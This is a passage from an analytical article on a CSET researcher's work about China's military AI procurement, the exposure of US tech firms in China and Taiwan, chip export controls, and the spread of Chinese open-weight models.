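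The CSET figures do not support Sun's other conclusion, that private firms are "doing most of the delivering". Sun relies on the share of suppliers without reported state ownership, but state-owned enterprises received far more of the disclosed money, and an award notice does not show whether the supplier delivered. Private firms may well dominate the narrower business of installing DeepSeek models, for which Sun cites separate research by the Jamestown Foundation.

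Other evidence suggests that China's civilian and military industries remain poorly integrated. State-owned defence companies still get larger subsidies and have better access to the national research system, while private firms mostly supply the big conglomerates. Tengden's drone is an exception. McFaul and colleagues accept that newcomers face high barriers and that state firms remain protected, especially in major weapons. They also could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the changes they found. Many of the newcomers appeared while China's whole technology sector was growing, and some would probably have sought military customers anyway.

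Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat, Beijing made this change because the term had become an irritant in relations with Washington, but it kept the strategy. The awards in the two CSET datasets are consistent with this, but the data end in December 2024. By Sun's account, orders for DeepSeek's models accelerated throughout 2025, so the datasets miss an important change. New data may be harder to get, because China has already restricted foreign access to company registrations and court records, and Sun warns that procurement notices could be next.

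### Buying a way around the obstacles

Many of the PLA's thousands of requests for military AI were aimed at the obstacles that Bresnick described in 2024. Chinese experts had complained about poor sensors, and the PLA asked for software to improve weak or degraded signals. The experts had also worried about communication within drone swarms, and the PLA asked for networks to link unmanned vehicles. It also wanted systems to hunt for intruders on its networks and to collect and store more data. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract concerning trust in AI, under which it would analyse the uncertainty of a learning system and build an environment for testing it.

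The timing fits too, since the experts wrote in 2020–2022 and the requests followed in 2023–2024. But the buyers weren't necessarily responding to the articles. Other armed forces also want better sensors and safer networks, so the PLA would probably have asked for many of these things anyway. The match still shows that the experts' complaints concerned problems that military units were willing to spend money on.

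Contractors cannot give the PLA recent combat experience, however. According to The Decoder, Bresnick and his co-authors conceded in Foreign Affairs that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, including classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. They also pointed to Ukraine, where using autonomous drones on a contested battlefield has proved harder than developing them. Common technical standards are also hard to achieve, because separate units and suppliers have to agree to follow them.

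The PLA wants a great deal of decision-support software, although Bresnick had argued that centralised command could make it less useful. Distrust of officers could explain both the demand and the centralised command, because leaders who doubt their subordinates' judgement have reason to buy software that advises them and to require permission before they act on its advice.

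## US technology companies, chip exports and Chinese AI models

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American technology companies quickly helped Ukraine, mostly without charge. Maxar and Planet Labs supplied satellite images, Palantir's software informed targeting, and Amazon and Microsoft helped protect government data. Bresnick has also studied whether such companies would do the same for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In August 2025 he told Lawfare that his two reports on the question formed one big study, with the first covering the companies' business in China and the second their business in Taiwan.

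### What the companies could lose

Bresnick, Ngor Luong and Kathleen Curlee published the first half in February 2024 as the CSET report *Which Ties Will Bind?* They examined the foreign sales, factories, suppliers, research labs, data centres and investments of 18 companies that had helped Ukraine. None of the 18 had significant business in Russia. Apple, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft had extensive business in China, and Google, Cisco, Oracle and Cloudflare had less. The other ten had little or none.

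*Big Tech in Taiwan* (Bresnick, 2025) repeated most of the earlier analysis for Taiwan. It covered 17 companies instead of the original 18 because Google had since bought one of them. Google was the only one that seemed to have a larger presence in Taiwan than in China.

| Company | In China | In Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | About 20% of sales; 80% of suppliers operate there; 95% of iPhones and other main products assembled there | 48 of 187 suppliers make goods there; $394 million invested |
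| Tesla | About 20% of sales; over half of its cars built in Shanghai | Shops, service centres and charging stations, but no factory |
| Amazon | 32% of suppliers; AI research labs | 41 of 2,296 suppliers; a data centre; $261 million invested |
| Microsoft | A research lab that produced over 9% of its conference papers | A data centre; nine research projects; $281 million invested |
| Google | Some business, but no more AI research | A data centre; hardware research offices; $1.39 billion invested |

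The investment figures for Taiwan are unreliable. They come from a commercial database that omits the data centres Microsoft and Amazon recently opened, even though Amazon alone had promised to spend billions of dollars. Google's total also includes about $380 million for two data centres that do not appear to be operating. Google may therefore not be the largest investor. Its retreat from China and its hiring in Taiwan are better evidence that it is an exception. In June 2025 it was advertising 195 jobs in Taiwan, compared with 68 at Amazon and 29 at Apple.

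Bresnick considers the companies' reliance on Taiwan's advanced chips a major vulnerability, but he left it out. The omission matters less for his question than it seems to, because a war could cut off the chips whether or not a company helped Taiwan, while Beijing could target a company's business in China specifically because it helped.

Neither report predicts what any company would do. The war in Ukraine offers little guidance because none of the 18 companies had much to lose in Russia, so their behaviour doesn't show how a company would act if helping one side meant losing a fifth of its sales. Public opinion and the companies' own values would also matter. Beijing has reasons for restraint, since China would lose jobs and suppliers would lose orders if Apple or Tesla left. A company with offices and staff in Taiwan might have a reason to help defend the island, or it might just have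 more people to evacuate.

The ten companies with few Chinese ties include Maxar, Planet Labs, Capella Space, Palantir and SpaceX, so satellite images and targeting software may be easier for Taiwan to get than cloud computing. A company-by-company count can miss ties that an owner has through another business. SpaceX has little business in China, but Taiwan reportedly avoided its Starlink satellite internet service because Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla, has extensive links to China. Taipei signed with the European company Eutelsat and was reportedly also talking to Amazon, one of the four companies with the most business in China, about its satellite service.

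Bresnick and his co-authors advised Taipei not to count on automatic support, and advised American defence planners to ask the companies where they stand. In their April 2024 op-ed, *In a Taiwan conflict, tough choices could come for Big Tech*, Bresnick and Probasco urged Washington to give companies more reason to distance themselves from China. CSET lists a 2025 article by Bresnick and Aidan Powers-Riggs on how the AI rivalry is changing strategic calculations about Taiwan, and a 2026 article by Bresnick and Fanny Chao on Taiwan's difficulties in adopting military AI.

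### What he asked Congress to do

On 19 November 2024, Bresnick presented these findings at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on Chinese hacking. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024), he asked Congress to help companies move some of their manufacturing out of China and to pass a law requiring American companies to disclose their foreign revenue, suppliers and research, particularly in countries that might pose a strategic risk. He also said that companies that depend heavily on China should draw up plans for a Taiwan crisis and share them with the government.

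Bresnick opposed a complete break with China because mutual dependence "can stabilize bilateral ties and act as a brake on conflict". That dependence also gives Beijing leverage over US technology companies. He asked Congress to find the best balance between this benefit and the risk, but did not explain how to recognise it.

In Rev's partial transcript, *Senate Hearing on Cybersecurity Threats*, Senator Josh Hawley says that 80 percent of Apple's suppliers are based in China. Bresnick corrects him, saying that 80 percent have at least one facility there. He adds that the 95 percent figure for Apple's products came from a newspaper story and was already falling. When Hawley asks whether the companies could decouple at all, Bresnick says that they could not do so completely at present, because the electronics industry would essentially stop working. A company can open a factory in India or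 Vietnam, but the parts still come from China until a network of suppliers develops around it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal was less patient and replied that companies could move if they were willing to pay. The two men disagreed mainly about how long moving would take and who should pay for it. Another witness, Isaac Stone Fish, said that companies reducing their exposure kept quiet about it for fear of reprisals. This fear strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure, since Beijing would find it harder to single out a company that was only obeying the law. But if the details were public, Beijing could also see which companies were easiest to pressure.

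### Did he change his mind about chip controls?

Bresnick's best-known disagreement with current policy is that he wants tighter restrictions on chips. In September 2022, however, he and Nathaniel Sher argued in ChinaFile that planned new controls were probably unnecessary and might defeat their own purpose.

The plan came after SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, unexpectedly produced 7-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type, using older machines meant for chips of 14 nanometres and above. The US Commerce Department responded by telling American toolmakers that it would restrict sales of equipment for making chips below 14 nanometres. Bresnick and Sher thought that SMIC's method was inefficient and that the existing controls were working, because China still could not buy the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

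Bresnick and Sher expected a wider ban to hurt American companies instead. By the estimates they cited, it could affect 25–30 percent of sales at Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking equipment, which would then have less to spend on research. China could buy from other countries unless Washington persuaded its allies to join the ban. But they wanted "airtight, multilateral controls" on the most advanced technology, a policy often called "small yard, high fence".

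Bresnick's later articles are mostly about finished AI chips. Washington first restricted these chips in October 2022, a few weeks after the ChinaFile article, so he and Sher were not arguing against that rule. In December 2025, Donald Trump agreed to license sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best. In an op-ed for The Hill on 3 December, listed as CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025), Bresnick and McFaul had opposed relaxing the controls. Bresnick made the case at greater length in June 2026 in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*.

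The two positions are compatible, because in 2022 he opposed a ban on older tools but supported strict controls at the frontier, and he now wants strict controls on advanced chips. However, he now gives much less weight to American sales. Lost revenue was a central argument in 2022, but in the 2026 essay he mentions it only as "short-term profits". He does not mention the earlier article or explain the difference.

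In the 2026 essay, Bresnick writes that Chinese companies use older equipment to make usable AI chips, though the process is very inefficient. He and Sher did not want to ban this kind of equipment. They had also suggested that SMIC's breakthrough "may very well be its last", which now looks too confident. A supporter of the wider ban could fairly say that it would have made China's AI chips even scarcer, though only if the Netherlands and Japan had joined it.

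### Nvidia chips and DeepSeek models in PLA requests

On 20 April 2026, CSET published McFaul and Bresnick's main evidence for chip controls. A House committee was due to discuss bills to tighten the controls two days later. The two researchers had extended their collection of PLA procurement documents into 2026 and found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware.

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are subject to export controls, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using Chinese language models. That July, another unit requested a server with Nvidia H20s, a less powerful chip, to run simulations. In 2024, a third unit sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, an arrangement that could let the PLA use restricted chips without owning them.

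The PLA also wanted Chinese models trained on American hardware, such as DeepSeek's, which were trained on Nvidia chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another, in Anhui Province, wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber training range with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Others wanted DeepSeek models to help direct groups of unmanned vehicles or support psychological warfare.

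In an interview reported by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China's military "simply can't rely" on American technology that Washington could cut off, and that China already had plenty of computing capacity. The requests show that some PLA units wanted Nvidia chips, which contradicts part of his argument. Huang may still be right that they could manage without those chips, and many of the requests specified domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick say in the CSET article that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips.

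Controls are also a poor way to stop small military purchases. Sixteen H100s would fit in two AI servers, and a smuggler can move that many without much trouble. Bresnick thinks third-party distributors are the likely source, and has seen no sign that American companies supply the PLA directly. His point about models is more persuasive, because a company training a leading model needs far more chips, which are harder to hide. But ByteDance and Alibaba already train models on American chips in data centres outside China, which a ban on shipments to China does not prevent. Chinese labs have also reportedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and chip controls do not stop that either.

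### The case for selling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls cutting American companies off from China "a cure worse than the disease". ITIF (2025) argues that it will harm both the economy and national security. American chipmakers lose sales in a huge market, and their Chinese rivals gain customers. The Trump administration has made a similar argument, saying that selling advanced chips would discourage companies such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Matt Pottinger, a critic of the decision to allow the sales, called that idea a "fantasy".

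Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) contains the most developed version of this argument. According to the paper, strict controls make sense if delaying China by a few years would let American companies be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Otherwise, on the paper's account, the controls give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, while DeepSeek and Alibaba produce good models anyway. Zhipu, another Chinese company, had trained its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips. The H200 licences capped exports at half of sales to American customers and required sellers to check that buyers were not military.

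The Brookings article relied on a claim that AI progress had levelled off, which soon became outdated. By July 2026, American models were solving difficult mathematical problems and finding security holes that people had missed for years. But Bresnick takes seriously the argument about market share, which does not depend on that claim.

Bresnick argues that China is working to replace foreign chips while still considering some imports. Beijing decided more than a decade ago that relying on foreign chips was dangerous, and it is spending tens of billions of dollars to reduce that reliance. It has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, but it is considering letting some companies import H200s for advanced research. China knows Washington could restore the ban at any time, so American sales will not persuade it to stop developing its own chips. Stricter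 controls would therefore add little to its drive for self-sufficiency but would slow its AI development.

This deals well with the idea that chip sales keep China dependent. It is less complete on the demand side, because state subsidies do not give Huawei the revenue and experience with demanding users that it would gain from customers such as ByteDance. Bresnick's own figures partly address this gap. Huawei was expected to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equal to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors would produce. A company that cannot make enough chips gains little from extra customers until it can build more factories. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind and that export controls deserved much of the credit.

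The lost sales may also be partly beyond Washington's control. Bresnick wrote in June that Beijing had not yet approved H200 imports, and in July an American official told lawmakers that very few of the newly permitted chips had gone to China.

Bresnick expects the controls to have only a limited effect. Smuggling is widespread, and many military uses of AI, especially recognising objects in images, do not need the best chips. He calls the controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and wants the US military to use that time to adopt AI itself and prepare for Chinese surveillance and deception.

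### Against the "sledgehammer approach"

Bresnick is more cautious about broad restrictions on Chinese companies and universities. When The Wall Street Journal covered the 2025 study of contract awards, he said that Washington had to choose between investing more at home, sanctioning more Chinese institutions and preserving some cooperation. CSET quotes him as saying, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". McFaul added that the range of technologies in the data showed the limits of America's ability to constrain the PLA.

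His remark to the newspaper was brief and not a full policy, but his research helps explain it. Most of the suppliers in the study won only one contract. Sanctioning all of them would hit many companies that do little military business, while the PLA could turn to other bidders. In 2022, he and Sher also stressed how much the United States gained from attracting foreign scientists, a benefit that broad limits on research ties could put at risk.

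Advanced AI chips are different because few companies can make them and other suppliers cannot easily offer substitutes. Restricting this one product can therefore be worthwhile even if the rule covers a whole country. Intermediaries make a countrywide rule more necessary, since a seller often cannot know whether a civilian buyer will pass a chip to the PLA. Triolo warns in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls that began with a few technologies have spread to much of the chip industry. Bresnick's position depends on keeping the list of restricted products short, and he has not said exactly where it should end.

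### Cheap models that anyone can download

Chip controls cannot undo the release of a Chinese AI model. Bresnick wrote about this challenge in early 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 matched leading American models. He published an op-ed in Newsweek with Jack Corrigan and another in Barron's with McFaul, on the competition DeepSeek posed to American AI companies.

By the summer of 2026 the competition was much wider. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter them. Fortune (2026) cited a March study by Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in which Chinese open models accounted for 41 percent of downloads. Downloads measure interest more than business use, because they are free and companies often try several models for different tasks.

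Bresnick told the Financial Times in mid-July 2026 that there might soon be "models open to everybody" that could find vulnerabilities in code on their own. Duncan writes in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that British government researchers judged one Chinese model released in June to be about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months the year before. Open models can help defenders too. When hackers attacked Hugging Face that July, the safeguards on commercial AI tools hindered the company's response, so it used a Chinese model instead.

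On 22 July, Bresnick told The Washington Post that the US government was in "a really hairy position" and still "trying to find its feet". Officials had delayed the release of the newest American models because they feared hackers would use them, while Moonshot AI and Alibaba were about to make their latest models freely available. A delay gives companies time to repair their systems, but that time gets shorter as Chinese models catch up. Bresnick also wrote about Washington's changes of course in a Barron's op-ed on 7 August, *How America’s Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China’s Hands* (2026).

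Chinese companies still had trouble finding enough computing power to serve their customers. Days after Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July, demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers.
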